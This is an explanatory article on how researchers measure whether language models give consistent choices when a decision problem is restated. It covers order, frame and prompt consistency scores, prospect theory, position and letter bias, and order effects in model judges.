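# Order, Frame and Prompt Consistency: Do Language Models Give Stable Answers to Equivalent Decision Problems?

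## When are two decision problems the same?

People increasingly use language models to help with decisions or to carry out long tasks independently. Order consistency, frame consistency and prompt consistency measure how stable the models' choices are when a decision problem is restated. Tests of order consistency swap the positions of the options, tests of frame consistency describe the outcomes once as gains and once as losses, and tests of prompt consistency change the instructions around the options. Psychologists gave people restated problems decades before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

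*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) defined the three scores for a study of 20 models. One of its problems offers a choice between an 80% chance of $5,000 (otherwise nothing) and $3,500 for certain. Suppose the gamble is option A and the sure sum is option B.

An experimenter can restate this choice by listing the sure $3,500 first, as option A, and the gamble second, without changing the money or the odds. The experimenter can also change the instructions. Ge and colleagues told the model in some runs to answer with "A" or "B" only, in others to add one brief sentence of explanation, and in others to add a brief mathematical explanation. A model that has to explain its answer writes more, and may reason more as it writes, but it faces the same two options.

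In the loss version, the researchers put the word "Lose" in front of each option, so the choice is between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500. The best possible result is now breaking even, which was the worst possible result in the original. The two versions have the same numbers and structure but different outcomes, and whether a sensible person should give matching answers depends on how they treat risk.

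### Prospects and attitudes to risk

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, used the word prospect for an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, where the probabilities add up to one. The $5,000 gamble is a prospect, and so is the sure $3,500, with a single outcome at probability one. A prospect's expected value is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

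EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The gamble's expected value is 0.80 × $5,000 + 0.20 × $0 = $4,000, which is higher than the sure $3,500. In the loss version, the expected values are −$4,000 for the gamble and −$3,500 for the sure loss, so the sure option's is higher.

A risk-neutral chooser always takes the option with the higher expected value. Ge and colleagues compare their models with such a chooser, which they call *economicus*, and with a sample of 360 people. A risk-averse chooser prefers a sure sum to any gamble with the same expected value, and a risk-seeking chooser prefers the gamble. Risk attitude can be expressed as a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that someone values exactly as much as the gamble. A risk-neutral person's certainty equivalent for the $5,000 gamble is $4,000. Someone who would swap the gamble for $3,200 is risk-averse and will take the $3,500. They are not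 making a mistake by giving up $500 of expected value, because they prefer to avoid the uncertainty.

Most people lean the same way. Kahneman and Tversky gave 95 respondents a close relative of this problem, in Israeli pounds and with imaginary stakes: an 80% chance of 4,000, or 3,000 for sure. Eighty per cent took the sure 3,000, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the researchers turned both amounts into losses, 92% gambled, although the gamble now had the worse expected value. The respondents were mostly risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses. (The researchers also prepared two versions of every problem with the left and right positions exchanged, so the worry about order is at least as old as this literature.)

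### One prompt, many answers

A language model given the $5,000 problem ten times, in identical wording, may pick the gamble seven times and the sure sum three times. A model writes its reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then draws one, using a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the software draws according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift the draw towards the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one.

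At any temperature above zero, a model has a choice probability for each option in a given prompt, and a single answer is one random draw. Researchers estimate the choice probability of an option as the share of repeated runs in which the model picks it. Ge and colleagues ran every prompt ten times at temperature 1, discarded replies that contained no valid choice, and computed the share from the rest. Their results were qualitatively similar with fifty runs. They count choices of the same reference option in every version of a problem. If that option is the gamble, they count choices of the gamble regardless of its position in the list or the letter attached to it.

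Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee a single answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment that drew 1,000 replies at temperature 0 to one request about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The replies differed because the servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which changes the rounding. A tiny difference in rounding can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. When the company rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 replies were identical.

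Two versions of a decision problem should be compared by the model's choice probabilities, because single answers can differ by chance. Suppose a model picks the gamble 60% of the time whether the gamble comes first or second. Order has no effect on this model, but if each version is run once, the two choices will differ in 48% of such comparisons (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

### Description invariance

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) defined a decision problem by its options, their possible outcomes, and the probabilities that connect the two. Two versions are the same problem if they agree on all three, however different they look.

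*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) states the corresponding rule, description invariance: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". The paper lists it with three other rules behind the standard theory of rational choice. Cancellation requires ignoring circumstances in which all options lead to the same result. Transitivity requires someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z. Dominance requires taking an option that is better in one circumstance and no worse in any other. Many theorists had by then given up cancellation, and some had given up transitivity, but Tversky and Kahneman knew of nobody who rejected invariance. Most theories do not list it as an assumption, because they define an option only by its outcomes and probabilities, so its wording cannot affect the preference.

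The best-known demonstration that people break the rule is the disease problem from the 1981 paper. The United States is preparing for an outbreak that will probably kill 600 people, and officials must choose between two programmes. One group of 152 respondents read that 200 people will be saved under the first programme, while under the second there is a one-third probability that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds probability that nobody will. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second offers one chance in three that nobody will die, against two chances in three that all 600 will. In this group, only 22% chose the first programme.

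If 200 of 600 live, 400 die, so the versions describe the same programmes. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the respondents would have chosen differently under the other wording. The sure programme and the gamble both save 200 people on average, so expected value gives no reason to prefer either. A firm preference for either would be unobjectionable, but the rule forbids switching when only the wording changes. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave current models an adapted disease problem in both wordings. They likewise treated the safe choice as a preference and did not mark it right or wrong. They also warned that well-known problems of this kind may be in the models' training data.

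Later studies have also found this effect in people, though the original gap was relatively large. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports a pooled analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems, in which 63% chose the sure option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries also found a clear effect. Framing affects choices about real illnesses too. In a study described in the 1986 paper, respondents compared surgery with radiation for lung cancer. When the figures gave the number of patients still alive at each stage, 18% favoured radiation, compared with 44% when the same outcomes were given as the number dead. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

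Equivalent versions can also differ in how they divide a gamble into stages, rather than in whether they describe outcomes as gains or losses. In another 1981 experiment, where one participant in ten played for real money, players had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage. Before the game began, they had to choose whether they would then get a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and 74% chose the $30. Multiplying the probabilities of the two stages gives an equivalent choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When people saw the choice in that form, 42% chose the $30.

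Whether the two disease wordings are equivalent depends on how people read the numbers. The psychologist David Mandel argued that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the sure programme is better in the first version than in the second, so switching is reasonable. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the gap shrank from 58% against 26% to 59% against 43%, but the reduction was too small to rule out chance. *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, reports a repeat of the experiment with about two and a half times as many people per condition, which found a strong effect even with "exactly" included.

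Another objection is that the sure option mentions the 200 survivors and leaves the reader to infer what happens to the other 400, while the gamble states both of its outcomes. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that the effect persists when the missing outcome is stated. So the classic result is probably, at least in large part, a failure of invariance. The objection is still a useful warning for anyone writing test problems. Tversky and Kahneman's standard was that the chooser, on reflection, would accept the two descriptions as the same problem, and a careless restatement can fail that standard unnoticed.

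Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper describes two ways a chooser could satisfy invariance. One is to translate every version into a common form before deciding, for example by always counting survivors. The other is to choose by expected value, which stays the same however the outcomes are worded. A model that calculates expected values will therefore appear consistent on the $5,000 problem even if it has no special resistance to wording effects. The same calculation doesn't guarantee consistency on the disease problem, because the options tie and something else has to settle the choice.

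### Three relations between versions

Checking a model's choices against invariance means knowing what the second answer should be, and that depends on the restatement.

| Restatement | What should happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions, or the same outcomes in other words | The same option wins | A model that prefers the gamble still prefers it when it must add an explanation |
| Options trade places | The same option wins under the other letter | The answer "A" becomes "B" |
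| Every gain becomes a loss of the same size | The winner reverses, if the chooser is risk-neutral | The gamble wins over gains, the sure amount over losses |

If the two options swap places, a model that answers "A" both times has picked a different option each time. This is easy to mistake for a consistent choice, and counting how often the model picks the reference option avoids the error.

The reversal in the last row follows from risk neutrality, not from description invariance, because the sign flip changes the outcomes, whereas the disease problem only rewords them. A firmly risk-averse chooser could coherently choose the sure option both times, taking the $3,500 gain in the original and the $3,500 loss in the loss version.

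The research literature uses its terms loosely. Ge and colleagues use "consistency" when they define their scores, "stability" when asking a model for an explanation doesn't change its choices, and "order-invariant" to describe models. They call a difference between groups of models "robust" when it persists after the prompt's opening words are changed. Kühberger uses "robust" for the framing effect, which is itself an inconsistency.

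From here on, consistency means agreement between a model's choice probabilities in different versions of a problem, after accounting for which of the three relations applies. Decisiveness is how far the choice probability lies from an even split. Same-prompt disagreement is how often repeated runs of the same prompt give different answers. A model that chose by fair coin toss would pick the gamble in about half of its runs under every version, so it would be almost perfectly consistent even though it was as indecisive as possible.

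## How are the three consistency scores calculated?

Ge and colleagues presented their three scores at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested every model on three pairs of prospects, which they restated in many ways.

| First prospect | Second prospect | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
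| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

A gamble that doesn't win pays nothing. The stakes run from a few dollars to thousands, and the options in the first pair are almost tied. The researchers based the pairs on classic psychology problems but changed the numbers so that models would be less likely to have memorised an answer.

Each pair appears once as gains and once as losses, which makes six questions with explicit odds. The other questions give no probabilities, so the model has to judge each option from a history of its past payoffs. In an example from the slides for Ge and colleagues' talk, the gamble paid 5, 0, 5, 5 and 5, and the sure sum paid 3.5 all five times. The actual histories contain 20 or 100 payoffs, drawn at random from the prospects in the table. Every pair has four histories of each length in both the gain and the loss version, which adds 48 questions.

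Each of these 54 base questions appears in two orders, and each order appears with three explanation requests (a letter only, a letter with one sentence, or a letter with brief mathematics). That makes 54 × 2 × 3 = 324 prompts. Each model answers every prompt ten times, for a total of 3,240 replies.

The 20 models include seven well-known ones: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and DeepSeek's Chat and R1. Another seven are open Qwen and Olmo models, which anyone can download. The remaining six are snapshots of Olmo models taken earlier in training, so 14 of the models are finished. The 360 people were US residents recruited online. They each answered six questions and earned an average of $24 an hour.

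### Order and prompt consistency

Order consistency and prompt consistency share a formula:

consistency = 1 − average of (highest p − lowest p)

Here p is the choice probability of the reference option. For order consistency, the highest and lowest p come from the two orders of the same problem. For prompt consistency, they come from the three explanation requests. Everything else in the prompt stays fixed, and the average covers all problems. A score of 1 means p is the same in every version of each problem. A score of 0 means that in every problem the model always picks the reference option in one version and never picks it in another.

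Suppose a model answers the three gain problems with explicit odds, ten times in each order, with these invented results:

| Reference option | Choices when listed first | Choices when listed second | Difference in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.0 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |

The differences average 0.2, so the model's order consistency is 0.8. A model could get the same score if its number of choices stayed the same on two of the pairs and dropped from 8 to 2 on the third. Readers therefore need the individual differences as well as the score to tell whether a model is slightly unstable everywhere or very unstable in a few places.

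Suppose the model picks the $5,000 gamble in 5 of 10 runs when it answers with a letter only, in 9 when it adds a sentence, and in 7 when it adds mathematics. The highest p is 0.9 and the lowest is 0.5, so prompt consistency on this problem is 1 − (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6. Counts of 5, 9 and 9 would give the same score, because only the highest and lowest p affect it.

A prompt score slightly below an order score is weak evidence that requests for an explanation affect a model's answers more than order does. The prompt score is based on three counts rather than two, so it is more likely to include an unusually high or low one, and the same random variation lowers it more.

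The choice of reference option doesn't affect any of the scores, because counting the other option turns every p into 1 − p and leaves the differences the same size.

### Frame consistency

The formula for frame consistency compares the gain version of each problem with its loss version:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

The reference option is again the same in both versions. If it is the $5,000 gamble, p(gain) is the share of runs in which the model takes the gamble in the gain version, and 1 − p(loss) is the share in which it accepts the sure loss in the loss version. The score is high when these shares match, so the formula counts a reversed preference as consistent, as it would be for a risk-neutral chooser.

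A model that gambles in 9 of 10 runs over gains and in 2 of 10 over losses has a 0.9 share of gambles over gains and a 0.8 share of sure choices over losses. The shares differ by 0.1, so the score is 0.9. If the model gambles in 9 of 10 runs in both versions, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score falls to 0.2. A risk-averse chooser who always takes the sure amount scores 0.

A reversal in the opposite direction also gets a high score. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with a similar problem, 20% of respondents gambled over gains and 92% gambled over losses, so most people chose the option with the lower expected value both times. Their frame consistency would be 1 − |0.20 − 0.08| = 0.88, where 0.20 and 0.08 are the shares who chose the option with the higher expected value.

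### Decisiveness

Ge and colleagues report a fourth number, decisiveness, which is the average across prompts of max(p, 1 − p), the share of runs that go to the option the model picks more often. It ranges from 0.5, for a model that splits its choices evenly on every prompt, to 1, for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In the invented order example, the larger shares are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, so decisiveness is 0.70.

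Decisiveness affects how to interpret the other scores because an indecisive chooser can't be very inconsistent. If all the choice probabilities are close to 0.5, they are also close to each other. Two probabilities can differ by no more than the sum of their distances from 0.5. If decisiveness is D, those distances average D − 0.5, so neither order consistency nor frame consistency can fall below 2 − 2D. At a decisiveness of 0.6, neither score can be lower than 0.8, while at a decisiveness of 1, both can fall to 0.

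Some imaginary choosers show how the numbers fit together:

| Chooser | Order | Prompt | Frame | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher expected value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always takes the lower expected value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always takes the first option listed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A chooser that always takes the option with the lower expected value gets a perfect score on all four numbers, because none of them depends on whether a choice is correct. Ge and colleagues measure correctness separately, by comparing each model's choices with those of economicus, their risk-neutral chooser.

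A chooser that always takes the first option scores 0 on order. It also scores 0 on frame if the gain and loss versions being compared list the options in the same order. When the gamble comes first, this chooser gambles over both gains and losses, but the formula requires a reversal. A low frame score can therefore come entirely from picking by position, without any response to gains or losses. Low scores on both order and frame don't show, on their own, that a model has two separate problems.

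The coin's perfect consistency assumes that its choice probabilities are known exactly. If each version were run ten times, the counts would differ by chance, and the coin's measured order consistency would average about 0.82.

### Two groups of models

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, hardly changed their choices when the order of the options changed. They were also largely insensitive to whether the problem involved gains or losses and whether they were asked for an explanation. Conversational models, trained mainly to answer directly, were sensitive to all three changes. Both groups were fairly decisive, though the reasoning models were generally more so. The open models followed the same general pattern as the well-known ones.

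The contrast between reasoning and conversational models is least clear for explanations. Ge and colleagues describe reasoning models as insensitive to explanations, but also report that explanations affected the decisions of all models, and affected conversational models more.

The researchers identified the groups from the models' behaviour. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the two models' choice probabilities across all prompts. The correlation is close to 1 if the models favour the reference option on the same prompts, and close to 0 if their choices are unrelated. Among the seven well-known models, correlations were above 0.8 within a group and typically about 0.6 or lower between groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro formed the reasoning group. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat formed the conversational group.

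The split is probably not due to sampling noise. The researchers simulated 1,000 new sets of answers from the observed choice shares, and the groups remained distinct (p < 0.001). They also gave four models from each group prompts with three different opening phrases, such as "Here are" and "Please consider". Correlations averaged 0.91 between reasoning models and 0.31 between a reasoning model and a conversational one.

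The reasoning models' correlations with economicus were between 0.86 and 1, and the conversational models' were below 0.5. This probably explains much of the difference in consistency, because economicus scores 1 on all three measures. Comparisons within the open model families suggest that training for mathematical reasoning separates the two groups.

None of the three pairs of prospects has exactly equal expected values, so the study can't show how reasoning models choose when neither option has the higher expected value. Chandramouli and Gernand say the result on gains and losses holds "in the configurations they tested". That caution seems right for a study with only three pairs and one basic prompt template.

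Ge and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model of choice to the answers. It gives each option a subjective value u, which depends on the payoffs and probabilities, and predicts the chance of choosing option A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

When β is close to 0, the predicted probability of choosing either option is about 50%, regardless of their values. When β is very large, even a small difference in value decides the predicted choice. The researchers estimated one β for gains and another for losses, and capped both at 1,000. With explicit odds, both estimates for GPT-5.1 reached the cap. For GPT-4.1, the 95% confidence interval for β was 202 to 282 for gains but only 0.01 to 42 for losses, so its choices between losses depended much less on the options' estimated values.

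A language model can have a low β and high decisiveness because the fitted model has no term for the position of an option. If a language model always picks the first option, each option wins half the time across both orders. The best-fitting β is then near 0, as it would be if the model chose at random, but its decisiveness is 1. The estimates of β are also rough. Some intervals have zero width (221 to 221 for Claude Haiku 4.5 over gains), which suggests that the fitting procedure had trouble exploring other values.

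### Explicit odds and histories

Histories make up 48 of the 54 base questions, so any score averaged over the whole study mostly reflects how stable a model is when it has to estimate the odds from a list of payoffs, which is harder than reading stated odds. A model with perfect order consistency on explicit odds and 0.70 on histories would score 0.73 overall. Ge and colleagues therefore also report the scores for each format separately.

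The study has no consistency score for the change from odds to histories, which had some of the largest effects. All seven well-known models became less like economicus and more like the human participants when they saw histories. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1 changed little, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed somewhat more, and the conversational models changed dramatically. In their slides, Ge and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only explicit probabilities may overstate how rational models are.

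A model can be consistent and still choose differently after seeing a history than after seeing the explicit odds, because a random history can misrepresent those odds. The $5,000 gamble pays off 16 times in 20 on average, but about 9% of 20-play histories will contain 13 wins or fewer, and in those the sure $3,500 pays more in total. In the pair with prizes of $100 and $96, the expected values are so close that even 100 payoffs are nearly as likely to favour one option as the other.

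Order and prompt consistency avoid this difficulty because the same history can appear in both orders and with all three explanation requests. Frame consistency avoids it only if each payoff in the history of losses is the negative of the corresponding payoff in the history of gains, since otherwise the two versions differ in more than their signs.

### The comparison with people

The human participants were less decisive than the models, but their order and frame scores were much closer to those of the reasoning models than to those of the conversational models. Ge and colleagues were surprised that the change from gains to losses affected people less than it affected conversational models. The result did not change much when they excluded participants who averaged less than eight seconds per question. They did not ask people for all three kinds of explanation, so they could not fully compare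 people with models on prompt consistency.

Part of this result may be arithmetic, because a less decisive group must have higher order and frame scores. The frame score is also high if most people are cautious over gains and gamble over losses. Kahneman and Tversky found this pattern, and economicus does the opposite.

A more basic difficulty in comparing the human and model scores is that a model's choice probability comes from repeated runs of one model, while the human figure is the share of participants who picked an option. If half of the participants always take the first option and the other half always take the second, the gamble gets 50% of the choices in either order. The group's order consistency is then 1, even though position determined every choice. Similarly, if half of the participants always gamble and the other half never do, nobody is undecided, but the group's decisiveness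 is 0.5, the same as for random choices.

Individuals are probably less stable than the group scores suggest. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn note that people often make different choices when they face the same risky decision again. Earlier experiments had shuffled the sequence of questions, which might have explained the changes. The three researchers controlled the sequence in two experiments and found strong evidence that it had no effect on how consistent people were, which suggests that the inconsistency comes from noise in people's own decision-making. To compare a person with a model directly, researchers would have to give the same person each version of a problem many times, and the person may remember earlier answers, unlike a model starting a new conversation.

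## What should happen when the options swap places?

A consistent model should keep choosing the same option under its new letter. An experimenter can test this in four steps:

1. Choose a reference option, such as the 80% chance of $5,000.
2. Run the prompt many times with the gamble first, as option A, and equally often with the gamble second, as option B.
3. Translate each answer from a letter into the option that had that letter in that prompt.
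4. Compare the gamble's share of the answers in the two orders.

Anyone who skips the third step and counts letters will get the wrong result, as two invented models show:

| Model | Answers "A" when the gamble is first | Answers "A" when the gamble is second | Takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses mostly by position | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10, then 1 of 10 |
| Chooses mostly by content | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 both times |

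The first model nearly always answers A in both orders. A stands for the gamble before the swap and the sure $3,500 after it, so the model goes from nearly always gambling to nearly always refusing the gamble. Its order consistency on this problem is 0.2. The second model usually changes its letter and keeps its choice, so its order consistency is 1.

### Position and letter

An ordinary swap changes both an option's position in the list and its letter. A model that always answers "A" might therefore favour either the first position or the letter A. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answered questions about scientific papers chose D in 22 of 50 questions, although the right answers were probably spread evenly over four letters. D was also the last option, so the counts could not distinguish a preference for the letter from a preference for the last position.

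Four prompts can separate the two preferences. Two of them list the options in the usual way, with A above B, and the other two list B above A. Suppose a model takes the gamble with these probabilities:

| | Gamble has the letter A | Gamble has the letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble is first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Gamble is second | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The effect of position is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.5. The effect of the letter is the average of the left column minus the average of the right column, 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.1. An ordinary swap compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one, so it gives a difference of 0.6, which is the sum of the two effects.

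The effects can also cancel if a model favours the first place and the letter B equally strongly. Its probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.9 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.6 in the bottom row. An ordinary swap would compare 0.6 with 0.6 and give the model a perfect score, even though changing only the position or only the letter moves its choice probability by 0.3.

Researchers disagree about whether the options' letters or their order affects models' answers more. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute and describes a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which the letters mattered more. Removing them reduced a measure of GPT-3.5's bias towards particular options from 5.5 to 1.0. But *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which examines models' tendency to agree with users, reports that reassigning the letters had no effect, while changing the order shifted GPT-5-mini's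 answers by up to 23 percentage points. Which matters more probably depends on the model and the task.

A list with B above A is also unusual, which may itself affect a model's answers. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the options in tasks with images without moving them. One model, JEV-27B-VL, changed 2.2% of its answers when numbers replaced the letters, but 14.3% when the letters ran in reverse. Experimenters can avoid both familiar letters and strange sequences by giving the options random labels, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) did.

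### What averaging over both orders hides

Many researchers run both orders and average the results, a precaution known as counterbalancing. It stops an option from winning just because it was listed first. However, very different models can have the same average:

| Model | Takes the gamble when it is first | Takes the gamble when it is second | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
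| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Depends heavily on position | 100% | 20% | 60% | 80 points |
| Slightly prefers the gamble | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Averaging results over both orders makes a model that always picks the same position look indifferent, and it makes real preferences look weaker. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which tested whether models prefer text written by models, gives an example. Suppose a model takes the first text in 80% of comparisons regardless of content, and picks the model-written text in 90% of the rest. With both orders equally common, it picks the model-written text 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9), which looks like a mild preference.

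*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 of its own runs and found that the position of the options decided between 8% and 84% of the items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. Leaving those items out changed the measured preference by 14.5 percentage points on average and by as much as 42.

Newer models can be just as sensitive to order. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. It tested all 496 pairs of 32 qualities, in both orders and under eight phrasings, with reasoning turned off. The winner changed with the order in 18.8% of pairs for GPT-5.6 Terra, 19.8% for Gemma 4 31B, 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. Each prompt ran only once per order, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

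Yazan counted a pair as a tie if its two orders gave different winners, and he warns that this pulls scores towards 50%. In the basic phrasing, for example, honesty scored exactly 50% for Qwen3.8-27B. That could mean the model preferred honesty to half of the other qualities, or that position decided many of the comparisons. Publishing the difference between the orders alongside the average would show which.

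### Three or more options

With three options X, Y and Z, an experimenter can rotate the list through XYZ, YZX and ZXY, so that each option appears once in every place, or run all six possible orders. Four options have 4 rotations and 24 orders, and ten options have 10 rotations and more than 3.6 million orders, so rotation is often the only practical choice.

Rotation puts each option in each position equally often, but it doesn't balance which option comes before which. With three options, X comes immediately before Y in two of the three rotations, while Y never comes immediately before X. If a model judges each option against the one before it, rotation won't remove the resulting order effect. Running every order will, and it is practical for short lists. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) used all six orders of three job candidates and found that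 the probability of choosing the same candidate varied markedly from one order to another.

With three or more options, order consistency also depends on which option is the reference, which it doesn't with two. Suppose a model takes X in 20% of runs in every order, and otherwise takes whichever of Y and Z comes first. Order consistency is perfect if X is the reference option and 0.2 if Y is. Researchers should therefore report how much each option's share changes between orders.

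In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open models lists of 5 to 160 candidate answers. As the lists grew, the models' answers became more concentrated among the early candidates. This pattern persisted when the researchers reversed the numbering, so it came at least partly from position and not just from a bias toward low numbers.

### The same option under both letters

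Another way to isolate these habits is to offer a choice between identical options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. One test used each of 170 portfolios as both option A and option B. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first.

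The researchers call a model reflexive if it treats the two identical options equally. Their reflexivity index is

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two letters. Dividing by their sum corrects for any probability that the model gives to other tokens. The index is 1 if the letters are equally likely and 0 if the model always gives the same letter. A model that answers A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time scores 0.5.

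Buchanan and Foster also measured the bias in choices between different portfolios. A model's token probabilities come from internal scores, and at temperature 1 each extra point of score multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7. They modelled the gap between the scores for A and B as

score(A) − score(B) = α + (preference for A's portfolio over B's)

The intercept α is the advantage an option gets from being listed first and labelled A. A positive α favours the first option, and a negative α favours the second.

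| Model | Reflexivity index | Intercept α |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.59 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.001 | 1.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | – |
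| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | −0.57 |

Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, so they gave nearly all the probability to one of two identical options. Intercepts are available only for the seven open models, whose internal scores anyone can read. Qwen3 14B's intercept of 1.38 multiplies the odds of the first option by about four, which turns an even split into roughly 80% to 20%.

Averaging the internal scores across both orders also corrects for position, without weakening the preference. Suppose being first adds 3 points to a portfolio's score, and a model's preference for one portfolio adds 1 point. When that portfolio is first, it leads by 3 + 1 = 4 points, and the model chooses it 98% of the time. When it is second, it trails by 3 − 1 = 2 points, and the model chooses it only 12% of the time. Averaging the two percentages gives 55%. Averaging the score gaps, (4 − 2)/2, recovers the 1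 point of preference, which would lead the model to choose that portfolio 73% of the time if position had no effect.

This correction assumes that swapping the portfolios does not change the advantage. The advantage does vary between pairs of portfolios. Qwen3 8B's reflexivity index implies an average gap of at least about 5 points between identical portfolios, far more than its intercept of 0.30. On randomly chosen pairs, its intercept was −0.97, which favours the second option. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat α as an average over the particular pairs in a test.

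A low reflexivity index is harmless in itself, because nothing depends on which of two identical portfolios a model picks. The researchers also measured how often position decided a choice between different portfolios, using the seven open models:

| Pair of portfolios | Choices that position decided |
|---|---|
| One has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but higher risk | 14% |
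| The model values both about equally | 42% |

Each figure is based on 1,260 pairs of portfolios, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers read the models' internal scores directly, so random sampling of answers did not affect the results. Position had a large effect on close choices but none on easy ones, so the same model could look steady or erratic depending on which portfolios it compared.

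Option A always came first in these tests, so the results don't separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter. Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they used randomly selected tokens as labels, which suggests that position was the main cause.

### Model judges and "equal" answers

Developers often use language models to judge other models' writing, and these judges also see the options in some order. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and kept the summaries similar in length. Four judges then compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to name a winner each time. If a judge picked whichever summary came first both times, or whichever came second both times, it had reversed its verdict.

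| Judge | Layout | First both times | Second both times | Total reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Article first | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Summaries first | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | Article first | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Summaries first | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% |
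| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries first | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% |

A judge that tossed a coin would reverse 50% of its verdicts when the summaries swapped places, choosing the first position both times in 25% of cases and the second both times in another 25%. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3.1's 53% came from choosing the first position both times, so it strongly prefers that position. When the prompt puts the summaries first, GPT-OSS-120b's reversals are split almost evenly between the two positions, which could mean that its verdicts vary from run to run.

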